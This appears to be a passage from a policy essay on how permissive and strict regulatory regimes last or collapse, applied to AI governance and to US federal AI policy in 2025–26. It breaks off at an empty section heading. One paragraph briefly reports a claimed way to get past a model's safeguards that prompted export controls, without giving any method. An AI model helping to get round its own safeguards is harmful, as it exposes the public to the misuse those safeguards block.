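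They may be more dependable defenders than Meta. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg suggested to Congress that, to keep their Section 230 protection from liability, large platforms should have to show they have systems for removing unlawful content. Meta could meet that condition easily, but its competitors might find it harder. A company that asked for light-touch rules when it was small may later prefer strict ones if it can afford to comply.

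AI developers have less of this protection. Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, but a chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the section, have said they did not intend it to cover generative AI. However, millions of people and businesses use AI models every day and would notice if a law took one away. The 1977 fight over saccharin suggests that users can be a strong constituency when they risk losing a product they already have.

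### How strict rules wear down

Lobbying protects permissive rules between scandals and erodes strict ones after them. Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, explains this with an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. Suppose a rule saves each of 100 million bank customers $5 a year and costs each of ten banks $40 million. It saves $500 million and costs $400 million, so it is worth having. But a customer has little reason to spend even an afternoon defending $5, while any of the banks would spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to get rid of the rule.

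A crisis interrupts the banks' advantage by making it worthwhile for an ambitious politician to organize their customers. When the crisis fades, the banks regain that advantage. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". A new law is followed by half-hearted implementation, weak enforcement and finally amendments that shrink it. Coffee thinks rules against systemic risk, the danger that one failure brings down the whole financial system, are especially exposed. Even pension funds and unions, which usually speak for investors, may side with the banks if stricter rules would mean less lending and fewer jobs.

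Coffee wrote this in 2012, when Dodd-Frank was two years old, so later events can test it. The law had imposed tougher supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2017 the House passed a bill that would have removed much of Dodd-Frank, but it died in the Senate, where the veto points now protected the strict rules. A narrower bill became law in 2018 with votes from both parties. It raised the threshold at which tougher supervision applied automatically to $250 billion. Supporters presented it as help for small banks, but Dagher notes that it gave some relief to all but the largest ones.

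Silicon Valley Bank, which had asked Congress for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets when it collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also said that the 2018 law and the way the Federal Reserve applied it had weakened supervision. Congress did not restore the old threshold that year or the next, even though the failed bank had benefited from the loosening.

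### Why quiet years weaken support

Voters can stop supporting strict rules without anyone lobbying them. Joshua Aizenman's *Financial Crisis and the Paradox of Under and Overregulation* models people who don't know how dangerous the financial system is and learn from whether a crisis happens. Each year without a crisis makes them think the danger is slightly lower, so they support less regulation. After enough such years, the majority may want none, even though some regulation would still be worth its cost.

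In a simplified example with invented numbers, the economy is either risky, with a 10 percent chance of a crisis each year, or safe, with a 1 percent chance. Voters start out thinking the two are equally likely and update by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made what happened.

| Point in time | Voters' belief that the economy is risky | Their estimate of a crisis next year |
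|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 5.5% |
| After 10 quiet years | 28% | 3.5% |
| After 20 quiet years | 13% | 2.2% |
| After a crisis in year 21 | 60% | 6.4% |

These voters remember the evidence and use it correctly. But a risky economy would still go twenty years without a crisis about 12 percent of the time, and voters would then badly underestimate the risk. One crisis would then leave them thinking the economy is riskier than they did at the start.

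Aizenman adds that the public can't see how hard regulators are working. When strict supervision prevents a crisis, voters may conclude that the environment is safe and that they don't need the supervision. After a crisis that costs more than anyone expected, Aizenman argues, overregulation is likely, because the people who would bear the cost of excessive rules have too little say in writing them. The argument is theoretical. The paper's remedies include disclosing more information and making regulators more independent, but Müller's finding that independent central banks still eased off on lending rules before elections is a reason to expect less from independence.

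Politicians may exaggerate these swings. In a later model by Pooya Almasi, Dagher and Carlo Prato, voters can't tell which politicians understand a financial innovation. A politician who understands it wants to prove it by taking a position that an ignorant rival would find too risky to copy, so he or she loosens the rules too much when the innovation is fairly safe and tightens them too much when it is dangerous. In the model, the swings are bigger when voters are more polarized.

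### Strict rules that lasted

Coffee's curve does not fit every strict law, as these well-known examples show.

| Law | Later change | Years until the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bubble Act, 1720 | Repealed in 1825 | 105 |
| Glass-Steagall separation of commercial and investment banking, 1933 | Repealed in 1999 | 66 |
| Drug approval laws, 1938 and 1962 | Requirement still in force in 2026 | None so far |
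| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 | Small companies exempted from an audit requirement in 2010 | 8 |
| Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Relief for all but the largest banks in 2018 | 8 |

The Bubble Act barred companies from selling transferable shares to the public without permission from Parliament or the Crown. Dagher says that lobbying and influence peddling led to its repeal in 1825, at the peak of the next big boom. This fits Coffee's theory if the cycle can take a century. But businesses had learned to avoid the act by using forms of partnership, and prosecutions under it were very rare. It may have lasted so long partly because it did not bother people enough for them to campaign against it.

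Glass-Steagall's separation of commercial and investment banking also weakened before Congress repealed it. From 1987 the Federal Reserve let banks' affiliates earn a growing share of their income from securities business, first 5 percent, then 10 and then 25. By the time of the repeal, large banks had been combining the two businesses for years.

The drug laws are a better example of strict rules that lasted. Before 1962, a new drug could go on sale after a waiting period unless the FDA objected. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mostly about high drug prices. In July 1962 the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence. In October President Kennedy signed a law that dropped most of Kefauver's price provisions. It required manufacturers to prove through controlled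 studies that a new drug works and to get FDA approval before selling it.

Critics soon attacked the new law. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that it had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and cost patients more than it saved them. Congress has never repealed the requirement, but it and the FDA have added faster routes to approval, such as the 1992 program that allows some drugs for serious diseases to be sold on preliminary evidence of benefit. Companies still need permission before selling a new drug.

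### What makes a reform last

The political scientist Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows several major American reforms for years after Congress passed them. Patashnik argues that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it. It has to break up the institutions that would undo it, or lead people to make investments they would lose if it were reversed.

Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and abolished the agency that had set fares and routes. Airlines reorganized their networks around hubs, and new low-cost carriers entered. Within a few years, no regulator remained to restore the old system, and few companies could have survived its return. By contrast, a 1996 farm law tried to phase out subsidies tied to crop prices but left the farm lobby and the congressional agriculture committees intact. When prices fell in 1998, Congress sent emergency payments, and in 2002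 it brought back subsidies that rise when prices fall.

Both of these reforms loosened government control, whereas a backlash tightens it, but Patashnik's reasoning still seems to apply. The 1962 law led drug companies to build large departments for clinical trials, and gave them a government judgment of their drugs that doctors and insurers came to rely on. A company that has paid for trials has little reason to want competitors to skip them. Dodd-Frank also required banks to spend heavily on compliance, but mid-sized banks got nothing comparable in return, and they could say precisely which threshold they wanted Congress to raise.

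Patashnik's account is easier to apply after the fact than in advance, because one can usually find some investment that a lasting reform encouraged. It does suggest checking whether the companies regulated by a new AI law would lose anything if the law were repealed. A company that has paid for an outside audit might want its competitors to have to pay for one too.

### Whether laws passed after a crisis are bad laws

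Roberta Romano's *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* argues that American financial regulation normally produces strict rules that are poor but last. Congress acts in a crisis, when it knows least about what went wrong, so it adopts ready-made proposals that often don't fit the problem. Afterward, the veto points that delayed the law also make its flaws hard to fix.

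Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein reached a similar view of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) quotes their claim that legislation is "a one-way regulatory ratchet". They argue that a scandal can cause a panic in favor of rules, but that little ever causes a panic against them, and that firms learn to live with the extra cost.

The best examples may come from outside finance. Britain's hasty Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 required courts to order the destruction of almost any banned dog whose owner had broken the rules, even if the dog was harmless. Parliament relaxed that requirement in 1997. Animal welfare groups still object that a dog's type is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, but the ban on certain types remains, and the government added the XL Bully to it at the end of 2023.

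Coffee acknowledges that hasty reforms have flaws, but notes that deregulatory laws do too. Coffee argues that without a crisis the better-organized side wins, so the realistic alternative to a hasty reform is usually no reform. In Coffee's view, later amendments quickly remove most of the flaws, and the greater danger is that they also remove the useful parts.

Romano and Coffee are partly describing different things when Romano says crisis laws are hard to undo and Coffee says they soon weaken. Congress has rarely repealed a major financial law outright, which supports Romano, but regulators and Congress often narrow such laws through exemptions, thresholds and weak enforcement, which supports Coffee. Dodd-Frank fits both accounts, since after eight years most of the statute was intact but most large banks had won some relief from it.

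The drug laws complicate Romano's argument about quality. The 1962 law was a strange response to thalidomide. The FDA had already kept the drug off the market under the old rules, and the proof of effectiveness that the new law required would not show whether a drug could harm a fetus. Yet the law's requirement for controlled studies became a foundation of modern drug testing, and a later review of drugs that the FDA had cleared before 1962 found that more than 1,000 products did not work as claimed. The most durable part of the 1938 law, review of new drugs before sale, was also added late, after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths.

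*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) questions the premise, shared by both sides, that financial laws come from crises. It argues that many other kinds of events also lead to them, which fits Hail and colleagues' finding that scandals predict new regulation only weakly. It also argues that the coalitions behind these laws are "rarely built to last" and sometimes fall apart during the debate. If so, a strict law may become vulnerable soon after it passes because its supporters agreed on little else.

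Romano's remedy is to give crisis laws an expiry date. In the version described in *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (The Regulatory Review, 2018), a law would lapse after five or six years. A panel of independent experts would judge it against criteria written into the original law, and Congress would have to vote on whether to keep, replace or repeal it. Romano and Levin (2021), in *Sunsetting as an adaptive strategy*, add that fixed rules fit financial markets less well over time because new products keep appearing.

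If Coffee is right, however, the vote would come after the public had stopped paying attention, while the industry was still following the issue. Requiring a vote would keep Congress from ignoring the question, but it would not revive public interest.

Expiry dates can also work against permissive rules. Anyone who wants to end Section 230 now has to get a bill through every veto point. If the Sunset Section 230 Act became law, Section 230 would end two years later, and the burden would shift to the platforms. To get new liability protection before the old protection ended, they would have to get their own bill through Congress. Dick Durbin's office (2025) said the aim was to force technology companies to "come to the table".

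## Estimating how long a permissive regime will last

An expiry date of the kind Romano proposes would tell companies when a law might change. Most permissive regimes have no such date, so anyone planning under one has to estimate how soon politicians will turn against it and how far they will then tighten the rules. Almasi, Dagher and Prato's 2022 model, in which politicians overshoot to prove their competence, addresses the size of the reaction, and a short calculation gives rough odds on its timing.

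### Why a well-informed politician overshoots

The model has one rule, a cap on the share of a bank's money that can go into a risky new investment. The investment pays in normal times but loses money in a recession, a little if it is fairly safe and a lot if it is dangerous. Banks want no cap, because someone else pays for any losses beyond the owners' stake. The best cap for society is the one at which the owners' stake just covers the loss. Suppose the owners put up 10 percent of the bank's money. The best cap is then 50 percent if the investment would lose a fifth of its value in a recession, and 20 percent if it would lose half.

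Bankers and competent politicians know which kind of investment it is, while incompetent politicians and voters know only the odds. Voters also can't tell whether a politician is competent. The incumbent sets the cap before the election, and any recession comes after it, so voters can't judge the cap by its results and instead treat it as evidence of the incumbent's competence. Politicians care about both the public's welfare and reelection.

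Suppose voters are optimistic and see only a 10 percent chance that the investment is dangerous. An incompetent politician acts on those odds and sets the cap at 50 percent. A competent one who knows the investment is safe would also prefer 50 percent, but then voters could not tell the two apart. So the competent politician sets a looser cap, say 60 percent. This does some damage, but less than an incompetent politician, who must allow for the chance of a large loss, would expect.

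With some invented inputs, the competent politician estimates that the extra ten points cost society 0.06 percent of all bank assets, while the incompetent one estimates 0.15 percent. If both would accept a cost of up to 0.15 percent for a reputation for competence, the competent politician gains by overshooting and the incompetent one gains nothing by copying. The table also applies these inputs to a pessimistic public.

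| Voters' estimate of the chance of danger | The truth | Best cap | Incompetent politician's cap | Competent politician's cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Safe | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | Dangerous | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | Dangerous | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 60% | Safe | 50% | 20% | 50% |

When the facts confirm the public mood, the competent politician sets a cap that overshoots the best one. When the facts contradict a strong mood, the competent politician can set the best cap, because an incompetent one would not risk a choice so unlikely to be right. This second result is hard to believe, since it requires voters to admire a politician for defying them. Brooksley Born got no such reward for her warnings about derivatives, though her case is only suggestive because she was an unelected regulator.

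Dagher and his coauthors find that polarization makes the swings bigger because it makes looking competent less valuable. In a polarized country, people mostly vote for their party, so a reputation for competence wins fewer votes. When such a reputation is very valuable, incompetent politicians will do almost anything to copy competent ones. Voters then can't tell the two apart, and both are more likely to choose the cap that fits the odds. Polarization makes copying less worthwhile, so competent politicians can stand out by overshooting.

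Polarization makes overshooting more likely, but the equations also imply that once overshooting has begun, more polarization makes each overshoot smaller. In the example, doubling polarization moves the loose cap from 60 percent to 55 percent.

If AI policy works the same way, well-informed officials will sometimes leave the rules looser than they think best while the public is optimistic, and a later reversal may go further than the evidence justifies. But the model covers a single election, so it cannot predict when public opinion will change.

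### A simple hazard calculation

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per unit of time that a regime still standing will fall. A simple way to estimate it is to multiply three numbers:

h = (visible harms a year) × (share that become scandals) × (chance a scandal produces a reversal)

If h stays constant, the chance that the regime survives for T years is e^(−hT). Suppose there are two visible harms a year, a quarter of them become scandals, and each scandal has a 20 percent chance of causing a reversal. Then h is 0.1, and the regime has a 61 percent chance of lasting five years. These inputs, and the others in the table, are illustrative.

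| Scenario | Harms a year | Share that become scandals | Chance of reversal per scandal | h | Five-year survival | Years until survival falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 61% | 6.9 |
| Twice the harms | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 37% | 3.5 |
| A legislature able to act | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 29% | 2.8 |
| Both changes | 4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% | 1.4 |

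Because the inputs multiply, an election that removes a veto point can shorten a regime's life as much as a large rise in harm. A company that tracks only AI accidents would miss this. There is more historical evidence on the last input than on the others, and the weak link Hail and colleagues found between scandals and regulation is a reason to keep that estimate low.

Nobody knows the true hazard. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25 a year. The chance of surviving five years is then 53 percent. If the regime does survive them, the lower hazard becomes more likely, and the chance of surviving another five years rises to 65 percent. This is a reason to think that an old permissive regime, such as Section 230, is sturdier than a new one. But the same reasoning misled Aizenman's voters, who took each quiet year as evidence of safety. The reasoning fails if the harms are changing.

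### Where the calculation breaks

The formula assumes that harms arrive independently and at a steady rate, like unrelated car accidents. AI harms probably come in bursts, since a new model or a new way to misuse one can reach millions of people within days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides the life of a type of AI incident into six phases, as epidemiologists do with diseases. A type that developers have brought under control can flare up again if their fix stops working.

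If harms arrive in bursts and nothing else changes, a regime is slightly more likely to survive. Suppose the ten harms expected over five years in the baseline arrive together, in a burst that happens once every five years on average. Each harm still has a 5 percent chance of causing a reversal, so the burst has a 40 percent chance of causing at least one. The chance of surviving five years rises from 61 to 67 percent, because a regime can fall only once and any further reversals in the same burst make no difference.

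But scandals can also build on one another. A second case makes it harder for a company to call the first a fluke. If each harm is twice as likely to cause a reversal when it is part of a burst, the regime's chance of lasting five years falls to 52 percent. This effect probably has a limit, since people already angry at technology firms changed their views least in the Facebook experiment.

The rate of harm may also rise. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projected about 1,000 AI incidents a month by 2030 in its average case and more than 2,500 in its worst. If visible harms grew by 50 percent a year from the baseline, a permissive regime would have a 27 percent chance of lasting five years. However, newspapers could not turn a thousand incidents a month into scandals, so a smaller share of incidents would become scandals.

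Incident counts can mislead as well. The main public database of AI incidents relies on media reports, so it overrepresents high-profile cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes comparing harm with how much people use a system. If incidents double while use triples, the system has become safer per use, but voters still have twice as many incidents to hear about.

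The formula's worst flaw is that it counts harms without considering their size. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok produced about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualized images of people an hour at the peak of one incident. It also cites OpenAI's 2025 estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The total harm in cases like these may be very large, but it consists of many private harms that someone has to add up before they become news.

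The estimate needs a separate term for catastrophes. If each year brings a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would almost certainly cause a reversal, the hazard rate h rises from 0.1 to 0.12, and the chance that the regime survives five years falls only from 61 to 55 percent. These figures leave out the main difference, which is that legislators would probably write much stricter rules after a catastrophe than after an ordinary scandal.

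### Designs that change the inputs

**Incident reporting.** A law that requires companies to report harms, and requires the reports to be published, will make more harms visible. If it doubles the baseline number of visible harms, the regime's chance of surviving five years drops to 37 percent. But a regulator that hears about a problem early may fix it before it becomes a scandal, and a company that has reported an accident is less likely to be accused of concealment, the charge that hurt Cruise. If these effects halve the share of harms that become scandals, the chance of survival returns to 61 percent.

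The estimate also depends on whether the law combines related incidents. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding incidents together, while the European Union's digital resilience rules require financial firms to combine incidents with the same root cause. If one software flaw caused a minor medication error at each of 300 hospitals, a regulator that looked at each error separately might never respond, even though together the errors amount to a serious failure. Some harms are so private that only surveys or the companies' own data would reveal them.

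Developers' safety frameworks often contain "if-then commitments", which specify in advance what the company will do if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. For example, a company may promise stronger security and closer monitoring if a model could help novices build biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards in 2025 because models had triggered early warnings or because the developers could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

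If governments wrote such triggers into law, rules could tighten in steps that companies had planned for. That should lower the chance that a scandal causes a sudden reversal, because officials could point to a response already under way. A capability threshold might not help much, though, if the scandal involved a weak model that nobody had thought dangerous.

Companies can also weaken voluntary thresholds by changing their wording. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, codes the result that crosses a threshold separately from the action that the result requires. The distinction is useful because a company could keep its threshold and quietly weaken the required response.

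*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes moving thresholds, which would tighten requirements when AI capabilities were advancing quickly and relax them when progress slowed. The idea is borrowed from Basel III, the international bank rules drawn up after the 2008 crisis, under which regulators can make banks hold more capital during a credit boom. Moving thresholds would counter the usual tendency for rules to loosen during a boom. They are also harder to game than fixed ones, which a developer can stay just below. However, Müller's evidence on elections suggests that officials would be reluctant to tighten requirements when the design called for it, unless the trigger worked automatically.

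A scandal is more likely to produce a law if a bill has already been drafted. In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm gives the example of the 2020 hack of the software company SolarWinds, after which Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents. The law drew heavily on recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public. The winning proposals in gabsherm's examples, which also include the 2008 bank rescue and the PATRIOT Act, came through relationships inside government, so outside advocates may find this strategy harder to use.

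Many AI bills have already been drafted. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count more than 1,200 that state lawmakers introduced in 2025, of which almost 150 became law. If having a good draft ready raised the chance that a crisis leads to a reversal from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance of a permissive regime surviving five years would fall from 61 to 29 percent. Drafting bills before a crisis can therefore shorten the life of a permissive regime, which is often what the drafters want.

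### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark propose a more permanent arrangement, in which governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies the system would regulate.

They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry bodies lack the democratic authority to decide what society should tolerate. They propose that the government set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and that private regulators develop ways of achieving it. Each car company would choose a regulator and pay for its services. A private regulator might analyze data from the cars to spot dangerous driving before anyone is hurt. A regulator with that access would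 not have had to rely on Cruise's account of its collision in San Francisco.

A company could switch private regulators to get a cheaper or more convenient service. The regulators are not supposed to compete by accepting worse outcomes, because the government would check their results and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

Hadfield and Clark describe how this might work for biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming firms, which try to make models behave dangerously, and set a deadline for developers of frontier models to hire one. An expert panel would license a firm only if its methods justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists or other non-state groups produce dangerous toxins. The panel would rely on judgment at first and add more specific measures as it learned more. Someone would still have to decide how much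 confidence was enough, which again raises the question of how much harm to tolerate.

The proposal's weak point is oversight. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors, and Boeing's 737 MAX, for which the US aviation regulator's oversight was badly underfunded. They also admit that competition is hard to sustain if only two or three companies make a type of AI. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the market may work worst for the riskiest systems.

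They also warn of the opposite danger, that legislators may come under pressure after a high-profile accident to push private regulators aside and write the detailed rules themselves. Companies that expect this have less reason to cooperate with a private regulator that may not last.

This expectation could weaken the system even before an accident. Suppose, as an invented example, that a private regulator can spend $30 million on testing tools that would earn $8 million a year for ten years, as long as legislators leave the market alone. Ignoring interest, it can expect to earn about $48 million if h is 0.1, so the investment is worth making. If h is 0.25, it can expect only $26 million, which is less than the tools cost, so it would make do with worse ones and an accident would become more likely.

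Private regulators could protect the wider regime by taking some of the blame. After an accident, the government could revoke one regulator's license and leave the others in business, much as California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise but not Waymo. Voters might not accept this if they learned that the AI company involved had chosen and paid its regulator.

The schemes that states have adopted so far are weaker than this proposal. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes the voluntary scheme that the nonprofit promotes to state legislatures. Companies that take part get a mark of trust and more legal certainty. Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot of this kind in 2026, according to Fathom. As of July 2026, Illinois had the only AI law in the country that required an outside audit, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A bipartisan draft in Congress,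 the Great American AI Act, is closer to Hadfield and Clark's model because it would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verifiers.

A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 sets criteria for designating verification organizations, and another requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). In the baseline, a permissive regime has about a one-in-five chance of ending before that deadline.

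### Whether warning shots produce useful policy

People who worry about AI catastrophes often hope for a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that persuades governments to act in time. A warning shot resembles a focusing event, but it has to produce useful rules as well as attention.

Holly Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) argues that an AI warning shot would usually cause confusion. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI that controls hospital equipment and kills several thousand patients in intensive care. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One blames a power cut, another a bad software update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on. Elmore thinks such an event serves as a warning only if people already know what it would mean and what to do next. The writer Gwern objects to the term because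 a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and a developer can describe the same event as a minor bug.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk will society answer*, a 2026 essay, tests likely disasters against criteria such as whether they would be sudden, whether people would blame AI, and whether the anger would turn against AI development. An AI-assisted pandemic would be sudden and terrible, but investigators might never prove that AI had helped, and governments might respond by using more AI to find vaccines. Cyberattacks could worsen so gradually that people got used to them. The essay compares the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which led to fuel shortages and panic buying in the United States, with more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid that made less of an impression abroad. The comparison suggests that disruption to daily life matters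 more than technical severity.

Another objection comes from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) and finds that a warning shot alone would barely slow it. Suppose winning is worth 100 to a company, and whoever wins has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone equally. The company faces that risk whether it wins or loses, so it still gains 100 by winning, however bad the disaster would be. If it thinks its rival is more likely to cause the disaster, a warning shot gives it more reason to win. Liability would change this by making the company that causes a disaster pay for it.

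This argument is compatible with the backlash theory, because a legislature can impose liability. But it suggests that a frightening event will not make companies slow down unless the rules also change.

Defenders of the idea mostly make a more modest claim. One reply to Elmore instead uses the term "windows of opportunity" for periods when officials listen to proposals they would normally ignore, and recommends keeping some proposals in reserve. Another notes that ChatGPT's release led to a burst of policymaking, little of which lasted. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?* answers "Maybe" and says that using them requires preparing now. It adds that engineers could work out why the Apollo 1 spacecraft burned and change their methods, whereas AI developers often can't explain why a model did something unexpected.

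Both sides therefore recommend preparing early, and the history of stalled bills that passed after a scandal supports this advice. They disagree more about how much a disaster would add. Elmore thinks the gain will be proportional to the work done beforehand, while the replies allow for a sudden jump. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how a warning shot leads to useful change as an open research question and suggests using historical case studies to answer it.

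A company estimating how long light-touch rules will last can give less weight to whether the stricter rules that replace them would be useful. The permissive regime ends even if those rules fail to address the danger, as Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act may have done.

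## The United States federal government's change of course on AI, 2025–26

The US government spent 2025 removing controls on AI and much of 2026 improvising new ones. The change began when a company announced that its model was too dangerous to release. Congress passed no law in response. In the backlash theory, policy change starts with victims and angry voters, so these two years are a hard test of it.

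### Removing rules in 2025

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law for steering industry, to make companies share safety test results for their largest models with the government. Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), a further order on 23 January told officials to end every measure Biden's administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI. The AI Safety Institute, which Biden had set up to test models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race with China for "global dominance" and proposed dismantling regulatory barriers to win it.

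The revoked scheme had also let the Commerce Department collect the results of red-team tests. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that collecting them could have revealed the kind of risk that alarmed Trump's own officials a year later.

The administration and its allies had less success with the states. In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to the budget bill. Barring lower levels of government from making their own rules is known as preemption. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support, saying that Congress should pass federal protections before blocking state ones (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous*, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

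That autumn Republican leaders considered adding a similar ban to the annual defense bill, and the Democratic senator Brian Schatz promised to block the bill if they did. On 11 December Trump instead signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the states' rules stayed in force unless a judge blocked them. Veto points, which usually protect permissive rules, in this case protected the states' stricter rules.

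### From Mythos to the order of 2 June

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It kept the model from the public and gave it to selected companies and agencies, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software first. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. OpenAI soon offered a similar model to its own list of partners.

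Within a month, officials who had attacked Biden's AI policy were considering something close to it. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models only once they were "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". That week CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release (Goldman 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). It had already completed more than 40 evaluations. But it had little money for the job; in January Congress had approved up to $10 million to expand it.

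The White House's draft order was much milder than Hassett's comparison suggested. Developers could voluntarily give the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before release, and the draft ruled out licensing and penalties. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May with technology executives present, but called off the event a few hours beforehand. According to *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't*, by the lawyer Andrew Lee (2026), David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, had telephoned to object. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", Fortune (2026) reported.

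Lee concluded on 29 May that federal AI safety regulation was on "indefinite hold". Four days later Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, without a ceremony.

BGR, a lobbying firm, compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only two notable differences. The maximum review period had fallen from 90 days to 30, after some industry officials had pushed for 14, and the Commerce secretary had been added to the officials the agencies had to consult.

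Under the White House order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking ability to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If so, the developer can offer it for the 30-day review, and the government and the developer together choose the trusted partners who get it next. The order also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Companies' participation is voluntary under Trump's order, unlike the reporting that Biden's order required.

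People close to the administration disagreed about the final version. Sacks called it "a game-changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called it "a mistake" that was preparing the machinery for a licensing system, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *Trump Signs AI Model Executive Order*. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist who had been Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war", because nearly the same document became policy.

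The order also did not specify what would happen if the testers had not finished after 30 days, or if they and the developer disagreed about the danger, and this omission soon mattered. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reasoned that a developer could apparently go ahead, knowing that the government might retaliate. It also questioned whether the agencies could do the work, since the administration had cut the staff of the main civilian cybersecurity agency by a third.

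### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had just released to the public. The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. These controls can also apply to sharing technology with a foreigner inside the United States, so the directive covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

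The government believed it had learned of a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Just Security, citing the Wall Street Journal, says the warning came from Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, that competing models posed the same risks, and that it did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who had reviewed Amazon's analysis, said that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. Stamos also works for an AI security company, but he was not defending his own product.

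On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the safer of the two. Releasing Mythos first makes sense if officials worried most about who could use a model, because they could approve each recipient of Mythos but not each member of the public who would use Fable.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It accepted the limit as a temporary step but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, objected that appointees were deciding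 company by company who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to a report cited by the Center for American Progress, which identifies the clearance as the moment when government approval became normal practice.

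### How the voluntary framework worked from July to December

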